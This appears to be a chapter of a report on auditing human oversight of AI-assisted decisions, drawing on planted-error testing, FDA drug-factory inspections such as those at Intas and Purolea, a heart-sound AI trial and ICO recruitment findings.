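New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, used a form of re-performance to check a regulator's work. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must commission a yearly independent bias audit of the tool and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential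 problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". It attributed the weak reviews partly to staff not using the department's enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office. A file of 32 completed reviews would have looked like active supervision to anyone who did not repeat them.

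The 17 problems were only potential ones, concerning matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting, and nobody has made a final decision on how many broke the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to commit to investigating all 17. Even if only half were real, the department had missed most of them. The 32 companies were also not a random sample. They came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits, so the count doesn't cover employers that published none.

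The officials in this case checked companies' paperwork rather than an AI system's output. The case still demonstrates the method reasonably well for AI oversight, because in both situations someone approves another party's output and only repeating the work shows what they missed.

The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints process by posing as members of the public and calling the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools. Of these calls, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Reviewing files could not have revealed this, because most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

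### Planting errors without harming anyone

A planted error tests reviewers much as those calls tested the hotline. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls the method mystery shopping and suggests that organisations repeat it regularly, with misleading data as well as misleading outputs. The EDPS uses the term "anomaly injections".

The inspector in the 20,000-case office prepares 80 cases in which the system's recommendation is plainly wrong, modelled on the errors that the experts found in the re-performance. They use fictional applicants, because a wrong refusal on a real person's claim could reach that person if anything went wrong with the test. Several precautions protect everyone else:

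- The software blocks letters and payments for the planted cases, and the inspector checks the block on one case before using the rest.
- Someone outside the review team keeps the list of planted cases and is on duty throughout, ready to stop any decision that gets past the block.
- The office deletes the planted cases afterwards from its statistics and from any data used to train the system.
- Real applicants' deadlines allow for the time that reviewers spend on the test.

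The Houston laboratory took similar care when it sent fake evidence through its normal casework. For some fingerprint tests, staff volunteers gave their prints under false names. The laboratory limited these tests to property and non-violent crimes, because its rules would otherwise have required it to send the prints to state and federal databases. It used an internal list to keep the DNA profiles from its tests out of the national database.

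A careful caseworker may call the applicant, so the telephone number on a planted case has to reach someone who can answer as the applicant. Houston had the same problem with the police officers named on its test requests, so it told each officer about the test afterwards in case an analyst called with a question.

If an AI system only selects people for investigation, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the system did not select to the review queue, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone in it deserves suspicion. But the added people are real, and an investigation can burden them even if it ends well, so this method suits a first look at the file better than a home visit.

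Reviewers also need protection. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly. The office can tell staff that tests will happen within the next three months, without giving dates, and promise to report results by team. As few managers as possible should know the dates, because managers who know them can warn the reviewers.

### Would reviewers recognise a fake?

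Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, Houston's analysts completed 901 blind tests and recognised 51 of them as tests. They recognised some because the handwriting on the form was too neat for a police officer. Other clues were consecutive case numbers on a batch of blood samples, fired bullets that looked "too clean", and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gave analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a test and charged them a dollar for a wrong guess, then used their reasons to improve the next tests.

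All 901 results counted as satisfactory, but the definition of success was narrow. In one drug test, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box for fingerprint work, and the request was lost. The laboratory added another check but still counted the test as satisfactory. If a deployer reports a perfect score on its own planted errors, inspectors should likewise ask what counted as a catch.

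Airports have used planted errors on a much larger scale. In threat image projection, software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener gets immediate feedback, and the airport records the share of planted threats that each screener finds. Under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

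Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. Screeners at the airport had an average hit rate of 88%, but the raters judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. A screener who finds a gun because it seems to pass through the heel of a shoe has not shown that they would find a real one.

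Before the test, an inspector can check whether the planted errors are distinguishable from real ones by mixing 20 of them with 20 real errors from the re-performance and asking someone who knows the work to pick out the planted ones. If that person does clearly better than guessing, reviewers may also be able to tell which errors are planted.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The number of planted errors also affects the result, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that study missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same effect with road hazards, baggage images and mammograms.

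People may miss rare targets because they search for less time when they expect to find nothing, but lapses in attention may matter more. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributed most missed rare targets to wandering thoughts.

These experiments tested visual search, which is a different task from reading a benefits file. The effect probably carries over in part, since a caseworker who has seen fifty correct recommendations in a row also has little reason to expect an error in the next one. If it does, a test in which half the cases are wrong will make reviewers look better than they are. The 20,000-case office handles about 4,600 cases a week, and about 230 of them already have wrong recommendations. Forty planted errors would raise that share from 5% to just under 6%, which reviewers are unlikely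 to notice.

The effect also means that a detection rate can go out of date. If the provider improves the system so that only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors than before, so the deployer needs to measure the rate again.

Some researchers have tested whether planting targets helps people find more of the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers scattered 50 extra trials, each containing a T and followed by feedback, among 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no significant rise in false alarms.

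In a second experiment the students searched for two letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking showed that students looked more at shapes resembling the letter they had practised on, which may explain this. An office that plants only misread payslips may therefore train its reviewers to catch misread payslips and little else. When a deployer reports a high detection rate from a permanent programme, the inspector should ask which kinds of error it plants and then test a different kind.

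Planting errors as a permanent practice is not clearly better than simpler remedies. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people read each scan. For a single inspection, Becker and colleagues' results are also a reason to withhold all feedback until the last planted case is finished, because feedback could improve the performance being measured.

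### An announced week and an unannounced one

Laboratories have long known that people do better on tests they know about. They routinely analyse test samples whose contents only the organiser knows. These samples can be declared or blind, meaning that the analysts aren't told it is a test. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study that sent laboratories both kinds. The laboratories made more errors on the blind samples, both missing substances that were there and reporting ones that were not.

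Other inspections show similar reasons for the difference. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a sample several times and report the average when they know it is a test, but test ordinary samples once. It also mentions anecdotal evidence that some stop other work and recalibrate their instruments first. A declared test therefore measures a laboratory's best performance.

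Unannounced and announced tests both give an inspector useful results. In the 20,000-case office, the inspector divides the 80 planted cases at random into two sets of 40, so that neither set is likely to be much harder. The inspector puts the first set into the queue one week without the team knowing, and reviewers catch 4. Later the inspector announces a test week and plants the other 40, and reviewers catch 31. The unannounced week has to come first, because staff who have just been through an announced test will be looking for another.

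| Test | Errors caught | Detection rate | 95% interval | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-performance | 1 of 15 | 7% | 0.2% to 32% | That reviewers normally catch half of the system's real errors |
| Planted errors, unannounced | 4 of 40 | 10% | 3% to 24% | That they normally catch even a quarter of errors like these |
| Planted errors, announced | 31 of 40 | 78% | 62% to 89% | That they are unable to catch most of these errors |

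A gap this large between the two weeks would occur by chance less than one time in a million. Reviewers caught most of the errors when they knew about the test, so the office can't blame poor training or missing payslips for the 36 they missed in the unannounced week.

The inspector has to check two things before relying on the 78%. The first is whether reviewers who knew about the test overrode more recommendations of every kind. If they also rejected hundreds of correct recommendations that week, many of the 31 catches came from general suspicion. The second is whether the office added staff or let the queue grow, so the inspector should compare the week's pace with the usual paid hours, as after an observed session.

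The intervals are also valid only if each planted error is an independent trial. If one careless reviewer received 30 of the 40, the result reflects that person's work more than the office's. Spreading the errors across reviewers reduces this problem, but ten reviewers would get only four each, far too few to judge an individual.

Re-performance and planted errors each make up for a weakness in the other. Reviewers did no better on the 15 real errors than on the 40 planted ones, which answers an objection the office could raise, that the planted errors were artificial. The office could also object that 15 is a small number, but the planted errors gave a similar rate with a narrower interval. Adding the two together and reporting 5 out of 55 would be a mistake, because the inspector chose which errors to plant and the system's own errors may be harder or easier to see.

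### When attentive reviewers miss the errors

If reviewers had caught only 5 of 40 in the announced week, when they knew about the test and were trying hard, lighter caseloads would probably not have solved the problem. An experiment on heart sounds, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, shows how this can happen.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system on each. The participants had read that the system was 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its recommendations to imitate a system that was breaking down. The edited recommendations were right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third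 ten and none of the last ten.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The system was always wrong in the last block, so the participants accepted 42% of its wrong answers. Half of the recordings were normal, so someone who ignored the system and guessed would have scored about 50%.

Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the system's, and could then revise it. In the last block this group scored 52%, against 65% for participants who saw the recommendation first. The researchers had expected the opposite, because answering first forces people to think about the case. The group's initial answers had not become significantly worse over the four blocks, so harder recordings don't explain the low score. Some participants gave up a correct answer after the system contradicted them.

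Afterwards, six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves rather than the system.

The researchers did not measure effort, so we can only infer that these reviewers were diligent. That inference is fair for the group that answered first, because those participants had to listen and commit to an answer in every case, and everyone could replay a recording as often as they liked. However, this was a laboratory study with no patient to examine, and the decline was much steeper than most real faults would cause. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound also did not match the audio,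 so the researchers cannot separate the effect of that mismatch from that of the wrong recommendations.

Deployers commonly defend their oversight by pointing out that reviewers always record their own view before they see the recommendation. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends a version of this practice to test whether there is room for human judgment. It is good evidence that reviewers are involved in the decision, but the heart-sound trial shows that involved reviewers can still let errors through. The inspector should compare the first and final answers in the log. If reviewers often change a right answer to match a wrong recommendation, giving them more reading time won't fix the problem.

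The trial also suggests a harder version of the planted-error test. The inspector can plant the same fault in 20 cases on one afternoon, as if an update had gone wrong, rather than scattering 40 unrelated errors over a week, and see whether anyone reports it. Schlicker and colleagues doubt that individual physicians under time pressure are the right people to notice such a fault. Hospitals and developers can track the system's outputs across many patients, so the inspector should also check whether anyone at the deployer does.

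Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. People working with the system should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than people without it. Participants in the first block of their experiment failed the first standard, because they scored 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time. The benefits office barely meets the first standard, because review reduced wrong decisions from 15 to 14 in the sample of 300 cases.

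To apply the second standard, the inspector needs to know how well the office's reviewers decide without a recommendation. The inspector can test this by giving reviewers some of the 300 cases that the experts have already decided, with the system's output removed, and ensuring that nobody gets a case they handled before. If the reviewers are wrong in 2% of cases, the office made better decisions before it bought the system. If they are wrong in 15%, the system is an improvement and the deployer can defend using it, but the deployer still could not present the reviewers as a safeguard, because they would be catching hardly any of the remaining errors.

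## What do drug manufacturing inspections teach?

An inspector who re-decides past cases or plants errors depends on the deployer for records and access, and the deployer may tidy up the records and arrange the access before the visit. Drug inspectors have long faced the same problem. They also inspect a kind of human oversight, because drug companies must have people review each batch of medicine before selling it.

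The legal quality rules for making medicines, known as good manufacturing practice (GMP), cover how a company works as well as what it produces. Under US law, a drug counts as "adulterated" if the manufacturer's methods or controls break GMP, even if every tablet would pass a laboratory test. An inspector can therefore report a violation without finding a bad tablet. Similarly, under data protection law, a decision can be solely automated even if it is correct.

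### How an inspector follows a batch

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces US regulations that require every drug manufacturer to have a quality unit. This team has authority to approve or reject ingredients, written procedures and finished batches, and it must review a batch's production records before release. It has to be independent enough to reject a batch that the production department wants to ship. Reviewers in a benefits office lack that independence if they report to the manager who has to clear the queue.

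To find out whether the quality unit does its job, an inspector can follow one batch of tablets from the first measurement to release:

1. An analyst weighs a sample, and the balance prints a slip with the weight and time. The inspector compares the slip with the laboratory's log of who used the balance and when.
2. An instrument tests the sample, and software turns the signal into a result, such as the percentage of an impurity. The inspector opens the original file, looks for earlier tests that nobody reported, and checks whether the analyst changed any settings after seeing the first result.
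3. A second analyst checks the result. The inspector asks what that person saw, and repeats the check if the sample still exists.
4. The quality unit approves the batch. The inspector checks which records it reviewed and whether anyone changed them afterwards.

This resembles a financial auditor's walkthrough, but the drug inspector concentrates on places where two records of the same event should agree. The same approach works in the 20,000-case benefits office. If the decision log shows that a reviewer approved a refusal at 10:14, but the mail system sent the letter at 10:02, the office acted before anyone had reviewed the case.

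### What makes a record trustworthy?

Drug regulators summarise their rules for records with the acronym ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The definitions in the table come from *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021), which PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, wrote for its inspectors. The tests in the last column are suggestions for AI oversight.

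| Principle | What it requires | Possible test in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who did something and when, including any later change | Every reviewer has a personal login |
| Legible | People can read and understand the record, and search it if that matters to its meaning | The inspector receives a searchable log rather than scanned pages |
| Contemporaneous | Staff record an action or decision as it happens | Reviewers enter their reasons before the letter goes out |
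| Original | The company keeps the first record of the information | The log still contains the system's first recommendation after someone runs the case again |
| Accurate | The record is true | A review that the inspector timed has the same length in the log |

PIC/S adds that records should be complete, consistent, enduring and available. It also adopts a definition of data integrity from the 2018 guidance of the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator: "the degree to which data are complete, consistent, accurate, trustworthy, and reliable".

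Complete records matter most when staff can repeat a test. An analyst whose first sample fails can test a second and report only that one. A benefits office could similarly adjust the details of a case and rerun the AI system until it recommends a refusal. If the log keeps only the last run, it will show a reviewer agreeing with the system. An inspector should ask whether the log keeps every run, and look for cases that staff ran more than once.

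An audit trail helps only if someone reads it. PIC/S expects the trail to show who made a change, the old and new values, the time and the reason. If an administrator switches the trail off, the system should record this automatically. For critical data, the department that produced the records should review the trail before the company releases the batch, and the quality unit should verify that review where necessary. The quality unit should also run its own ongoing reviews, choosing some records at random and others by risk.

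An inspector of AI oversight can ask to see the deployer's last audit trail review, and ask who did it and what they found. If nobody has ever done one, the deployer doesn't know whether its reviewers rewrite their reasons after a complaint. PIC/S also recommends that if someone changes a signed record, its electronic signature should become invalid until a person has reviewed and signed the record again. A deployer could apply this rule whenever new documents arrive in a case that a reviewer has already approved.

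The PIC/S guidance is not legally binding, so even drug inspectors have to base a finding on national law or the GMP rules. The more important limit for AI is that the click-through office could satisfy all five principles, because each click on "confirm" is recorded with a name and a time, and the caseworker did make it.

### The torn records at Intas

In November 2022, three FDA investigators inspected an Intas Pharmaceuticals factory near Ahmedabad, India, that made drugs for the US market. On paper, the factory had what GMP requires. It had a quality unit, a written procedure called "Data Integrity", and second analysts who checked the first analysts' work. The list of observations the FDA (2022) gave the company was not a final ruling, but the FDA later repeated the main findings in a warning letter, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2023).

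The investigators found the first evidence by walking around. They saw bags of torn documents in a scrap room and under a staircase, and a truck carrying more was waiting to leave the industrial zone about 150 metres from the factory. One laboratory analyst later said that when he heard the investigators were coming towards his room, he tore up his printouts, threw them in a bin and poured acid over them. The laboratory's general manager had told an investigator that the smell came from a spill that staff had wiped up with tissues.

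The investigators could not have found those bags by video call. PIC/S says that remote inspections can assess how a company manages its data, but that checking the data itself normally requires a visit. In an office, the equivalent of the scrap bags might be a private spreadsheet or a chat channel where reviewers discuss the system's faults. The analyst destroyed his records in only a few minutes, so an inspector of AI oversight should get a copy of the log before the opening meeting.

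With help from Intas staff, the investigators then pieced some of the torn slips together and found that the times on them didn't match the laboratory's log. The slips showed that a senior analyst had weighed the same batches several times within about 45 minutes, which the FDA described as an attempt to hide discrepancies. An analyst told the investigators he had not reported all his results for amitriptyline tablets, an antidepressant.

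The investigators also repeated some of the work. To check that production areas are clean, laboratory staff count the colonies of microbes that grow on test plates. At Intas, one analyst counted the colonies and another checked the count. The investigators looked at the same plates and found at least eight with more colonies than the analysts had recorded. The analysts had recorded "Nil" for one of these plates, which came from the cleanest production zone.

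Some of the undercounting may have been unintentional. Intas said its laboratory normally counted merged colonies as one, although its written procedure required staff to count them separately. The FDA blacked out the numbers, so the public can't tell how large the errors were. But Intas had reported no result above the action limit in its cleanest zones from January 2020 until the inspection. A deployer whose internal checks have found no reviewer errors in nearly three years should expect an inspector to repeat some of those checks.

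In another part of the laboratory, the second check failed because reviewers looked only at the final graph. Software measured impurities from peaks on the graph, and analysts could change how it measured them. Reviewers could not tell from the final graph whether a change was justified. When the laboratory reprocessed some of the data consistently during the inspection, one impurity rose from within its limit to above it. Intas replied that it had misunderstood what the regulator expected. The caseworkers who cannot open the payslips have a similar problem, because they also see only a processed result.

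The scraps also provided a check on the reasons staff gave. Handwritten notes mentioned high humidity, low air pressure and a problem with a door stopper. None of these comments appeared in the official alarm system, where staff had mostly entered "Cleaning activity". An inspector who finds the same reason on hundreds of AI-assisted decisions can look for informal notes about those cases.

Part of the oversight worked at first. An assistant manager noticed the destroyed printouts on the first afternoon and told a senior manager. But the senior manager opened no investigation until the FDA raised the matter six days later. Intas had also recorded five earlier cases of missing documents since August 2020, blamed them mainly on staff error, and taken no corrective action in four of them. In a benefits office, an inspector should pick several errors that reviewers reported and find out what managers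 did about each.

### When people overrule the machine

In May 2023, the FDA inspected a second Intas plant in the same area. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Finds Poor Data Integrity At Second Intas Plant*, machines counted particles in vials, and workers revised the reports so that the company could export batches that had failed. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again warns drug facility where workers poured acid on quality data* quotes the FDA describing an "egregious pattern of recording and altering defect counts" since 2021, which kept batches within the rejection limits.

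These workers' changes favoured the company and made the record less accurate, but an inspector who only counted overrides might have taken them as evidence of independent judgment. The discrepancy was between the machine's count and the final report, so a log has to keep the original output. In an AI audit, overrides deserve a closer look if nearly all of them help the deployer meet a target, or if they stop once it does.

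Other drug manufacturers besides Intas have had data problems. PharmaCompass' *FDA 483 Alert* compares Intas to Ranbaxy, another Indian manufacturer, where the FDA found falsified data in 2008, and also mentions serious data problems at Wockhardt in 2013. *Our First of Many Drug cGMP Compliance Updates* (Schwartz, 2016) counts 23 GMP warning letters from the FDA's drug centre in 2015. Eighteen cited data integrity, and 15 of those followed inspections in India or China. These figures don't show how common falsification is, because the FDA sends warning letters only to companies where it has found serious violations.

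Inspectors also need to check promises to improve. After the 2022 inspection, Intas said it would hire a consultant to review its data controls, but a company that picks and pays its own examiner has some influence over the result. In March 2026 the FDA sent Intas another letter, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* (2026), whose first charge was a failure to investigate discrepancies thoroughly. Similarly, a deployer's plan to retrain its reviewers doesn't show that they now catch more errors, so the inspector should return and remeasure the detection rate.

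### Do unannounced inspections find more?

Inspections of US drug factories are almost always unannounced, but the FDA traditionally gave foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice. Investigators abroad also generally relied on the factory to provide interpreters, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the GAO, which audits US federal agencies for Congress. An inspector auditing AI oversight is in a similar position if they can't read a database and the deployer's own engineers have to explain it.

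GAO had warned that the long notice might let manufacturers fix problems before the inspection. In 2013, the new head of the FDA's India office, Altaf Lal, proposed that all inspections there be unannounced or at short notice. Chemjobber (2019), a blog that quotes the journalist Katherine Eban, describes one of the first visits, which the FDA had planned for a Monday in January 2014. The inspectors feared that the factory had heard about it, so they arrived on Sunday.

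The FDA paused this pilot in 2015 and restarted it in 2021 with money from Congress, according to Big Law Reporter's *FDA plans more surprise checks at overseas plants*. The first inspections under the new pilot began in March 2022, according to GAO. The FDA plans to compare about 250 unannounced inspections in India and China with about 250 that it announces at least eight weeks ahead. By May 2024, it had started 114 inspections in India (94 unannounced) and 28 in China (16 unannounced).

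The early results from unannounced visits concern logistics. Investigators twice arrived to find another country's regulator already there. One factory had gone out of business, and staff at another said they weren't ready for an inspection, so the FDA sent the investigators elsewhere the next day. Unannounced visits also cost more because the FDA decided to send investigators in pairs for safety, whereas most earlier inspections needed only one.

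Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged* reported that the FDA was still evaluating interim results from its pilot in January 2025. On 6 May 2025, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, but gave no comparison from the pilot. The FDA said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the United States, even though foreign companies had warning. This figure compares factories in different countries, so it can't show how much difference the warning made.

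The finished pilot may not settle the question either. In 2019, 13% of all FDA drug inspections received the most serious classification. If announced visits in the pilot had the same rate, 250 inspections of each type would give the FDA about an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 23% in unannounced visits, but it could easily miss a rate of 17%. The pilot also counts visits with up to 72 hours' notice as unannounced, and that is enough time for a factory to coach staff or rewrite some records.

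Inspectors of AI oversight therefore can't yet quantify the benefit of unannounced visits, but they have good reasons to make them. A deployer with 12 weeks' notice could clear its backlog, bring in extra reviewers and add reasons to old decisions. Surprise helps less when the faults are in the software, because a deployer can't quickly give reviewers access to a database that the system wasn't built to open. An announced visit with the right technical staff present may be more useful for those faults.

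### When a company obstructs an inspection

Even a surprise visit fails if the company can keep inspectors waiting at reception while staff delete files. Since 2012, US law has treated drugs as adulterated if the owner or operator of the factory that made them delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. The FDA doesn't have to prove what the inspectors would have found, so a company can't escape a finding of adulteration by hiding the evidence.

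AI oversight has no direct equivalent. Under the GDPR, an authority can fine an organisation that refuses access to data or premises, but the refusal doesn't by itself make the organisation's decisions solely automated. The GDPR's accountability principle partly closes this gap because it requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. If three months of the decision log are missing and the deployer can't explain why, the inspector can decline to accept that reviewers examined those cases.

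The inspector should still distinguish obstruction from ordinary difficulty. A deployer may need a day to find the only engineer who can export the log. The inspector can guard against tampering in the meantime by asking the deployer to suspend all deletion immediately and confirm this in writing, then checking the audit trail for changes made during the delay.

### Purolea and its AI agents

In October 2025, the FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic products, including some sold for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes insects, filth and leaves in the factory. The company had released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

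The investigators also noticed that Purolea had sold its products without process validation, the studies that show a manufacturing process works reliably. When they pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. Purolea also told them it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records.

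The missing validation was therefore the first clue, and the company's answer explained it. If the investigators had only recorded the gap, they might have ordered the missing studies without learning why nobody had done them. An inspector who finds a gap in an AI-assisted process should likewise ask why the step is missing and how the deployer decided what to do.

The FDA cited Purolea for failing to review the documents that AI had drafted, under the rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications. It did not object to the use of AI to draft them. If the company resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output that it uses for GMP work. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, a lawyer who thought the underlying problem was that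 nobody at the company knew enough about GMP to recognise bad advice.

If Richardson is right, a signature from the quality unit would not have helped. Someone who reads an AI-written procedure line by line can correct what it says, but will notice a missing requirement only if they already know about it. Inspectors can test whether a reviewer catches omissions by removing a necessary step from an AI draft and asking the reviewer to check the draft. Reviewers should also have a list of requirements from a source other than the AI system.

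Purolea is an extreme example. It was failing at basic hygiene and has since stopped making drugs. We can learn little from the case about how well a competent quality unit would review AI drafts, but the regulator applied an existing duty of human review to AI output without waiting for a new law.

### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug factories

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is working on more specific rules in draft Annex 22 to the EU's GMP guide, which covers AI in drug manufacturing, including systems that inform a person's decision. According to *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?* by ECA, a GMP training organisation, a company would have to describe that person's responsibilities, keep records of the process, and monitor the person's training and consistent performance "as with any other manual process". Someone might have to review every output, depending on how critical the process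 is and how thoroughly the company has tested the model.

Drug manufacturers already use a demanding test of manual work called a media fill. Staff run a production line with a nutrient liquid instead of the drug, so that any microbes they let in will grow. This is close to a planted-error test, because it measures what people do and puts no patient at risk. The FDA criticised the media fills at Intas because the company based the staff actions it simulated on earlier media fills, without considering what staff did during real production. Planted errors have the same weakness if the deployer copies them from last year's test and never updates them to reflect the system's real mistakes.

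The draft's phrase "consistent performance" could be a problem because a reviewer who accepts every recommendation is also consistent. Unless monitoring includes the detection rate, a company could satisfy the rule with a chart showing that all its reviewers behave alike. It is also risky to rely on human review where a company has tested the model less thoroughly, because reviewers may miss the errors that testing would have found.

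The draft would bar generative AI, including large language models, from critical GMP uses, but that may change. The EMA (2026) received about 1,300 comments on the draft, and *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reported that many stakeholders opposed a categorical ban. The agency therefore held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, which GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* describes as part of a reassessment of the ban. The questions in the EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* included how much human oversight a system with technical safeguards still needs, and whether some critical decisions would remain unsuitable for AI under any combination of safeguards and oversight.

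The draft was still not final in August 2026, according to the vendor IntuitionLabs (2026). Scilife, another vendor, reports that EMA's inspectors aimed to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. An inspector can borrow the idea of treating human review as a manual process that needs monitoring, but can't cite the annex as a legal requirement until the Commission adopts it.

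### What does not transfer

The recount at Intas was convincing because the colonies were still on the plates. Drug regulators can also retest a medicine against a numerical limit, and GMP Publishing reports that the FDA is expanding its testing of medicines already on the market. No such measurement can settle a disagreement between benefits experts about a case. An employer that rejects an applicant on an AI system's advice will not find out how well that person would have done the job.

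Sampling is also harder with benefit applications than with tablets. Tablets from one batch should be nearly identical, so testing a few provides evidence about thousands. Applications vary, and a reviewer who handles simple renewals well may miss most errors in claims from self-employed people. An inspector needs enough cases of each important type, which can require a much larger sample than a laboratory would use.

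A batch of tablets can wait in a warehouse while the quality unit reads its records. An AI system that blocks suspicious card payments has to act within seconds, so nobody can review each decision before it takes effect. The deployer can still have a separate team that checks a sample afterwards and stops the system if there are too many errors, but by then some customers will have had payments refused.

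Drug inspectors' methods are also better at exposing concealment than inattention. The Intas analysts hid results, which left records that contradicted each other. A caseworker who clicks "confirm" every fifty seconds has nothing to falsify, so the log, the login records and the refusal letters will all match. An inspector can compare those records to establish that the log is genuine, but still needs re-performance or planted errors to find out whether the caseworker would notice a wrong refusal.

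## What have data protection authorities found?

Data protection authorities and courts have also had to decide whether the people who approve an automated system's output make any difference. The authorities have mostly worked from documents and the organisations' own explanations, whereas drug inspectors can compare a record with a test plate or a weighing slip. None of the outcomes in the cases below depended on a measured detection rate, so the cases are more useful for judging whether anyone was really involved than how well reviewers catch errors.

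### Recruiters who read only the best applications

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers talked to the ICO about the automated tools they use to recruit staff. Some tools score CVs and written answers, and others score psychometric games or video interviews. Most employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They said hiring managers reviewed the scores, usually on a dashboard, and chose by hand who went through to the next stage.

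But the main finding of the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, is that many of these employers are probably making solely automated decisions. Its chapter *Meaningful human involvement* explains why. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when applications piled up, and the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

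The chapter includes a case study of a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green and lets the manager read the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button each time, while green candidates in the same recruitment round get a real human decision.

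Averages can hide this pattern. Suppose 1,000 people apply and a manager handles them as in the table, which uses invented figures.

| Score | Candidates | Time spent on each | Put through to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 200 | 5 minutes | 140 |
| Amber | 250 | 1 minute | 30 |
| Red | 550 | 3 seconds | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 77 seconds on average | 170 |

An average review time of 77 seconds might be defensible for a short form, and the manager showed independent judgment by turning down 60 green candidates after reading their answers. But the manager spent only three seconds on each of more than half of the applicants and advanced none of them. An inspector with the decision log should therefore calculate review times and override rates separately for each score band, starting with the band where the system's output hurts people most.

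The employer might reply that the red candidates were all unsuitable. The inspector can test this by having experts judge a random sample of red applications with the scores hidden. If the experts would have rejected all 59 people in a sample, that supports the claim that fewer than 5% of the red rejections were mistakes. This is good evidence that the tool's red scores are accurate, but not that the manager was involved in the decisions. The inspector could plant some strong fictional applications with red scores to find out whether the manager would notice a mistake.

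Substantive review of every candidate may take a lot of staff time. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 830 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work for one person. The company presumably bought the tool to avoid that work. The ICO acknowledges this tension and says it was most noticeable where employers rejected people.

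Employers in Britain may lawfully let the tool decide instead, if they apply the legal safeguards. Many of the employers the ICO spoke to had not put these safeguards in place because they didn't believe they were making automated decisions, although many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. An employer that admits its managers don't read red applications, and offers those candidates a proper human review on request, is in a better position than one that insists its managers read everything.

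### What counts as a person's contribution?

Some employers could point to psychologists or hiring managers who had helped design the scoring model. The ICO does not accept this as human involvement in a hiring decision, because the design work happens before anyone applies and can't change the result for a particular person. In a benefits office, an expert committee that approved the system's rules last year would not count as a reviewer either.

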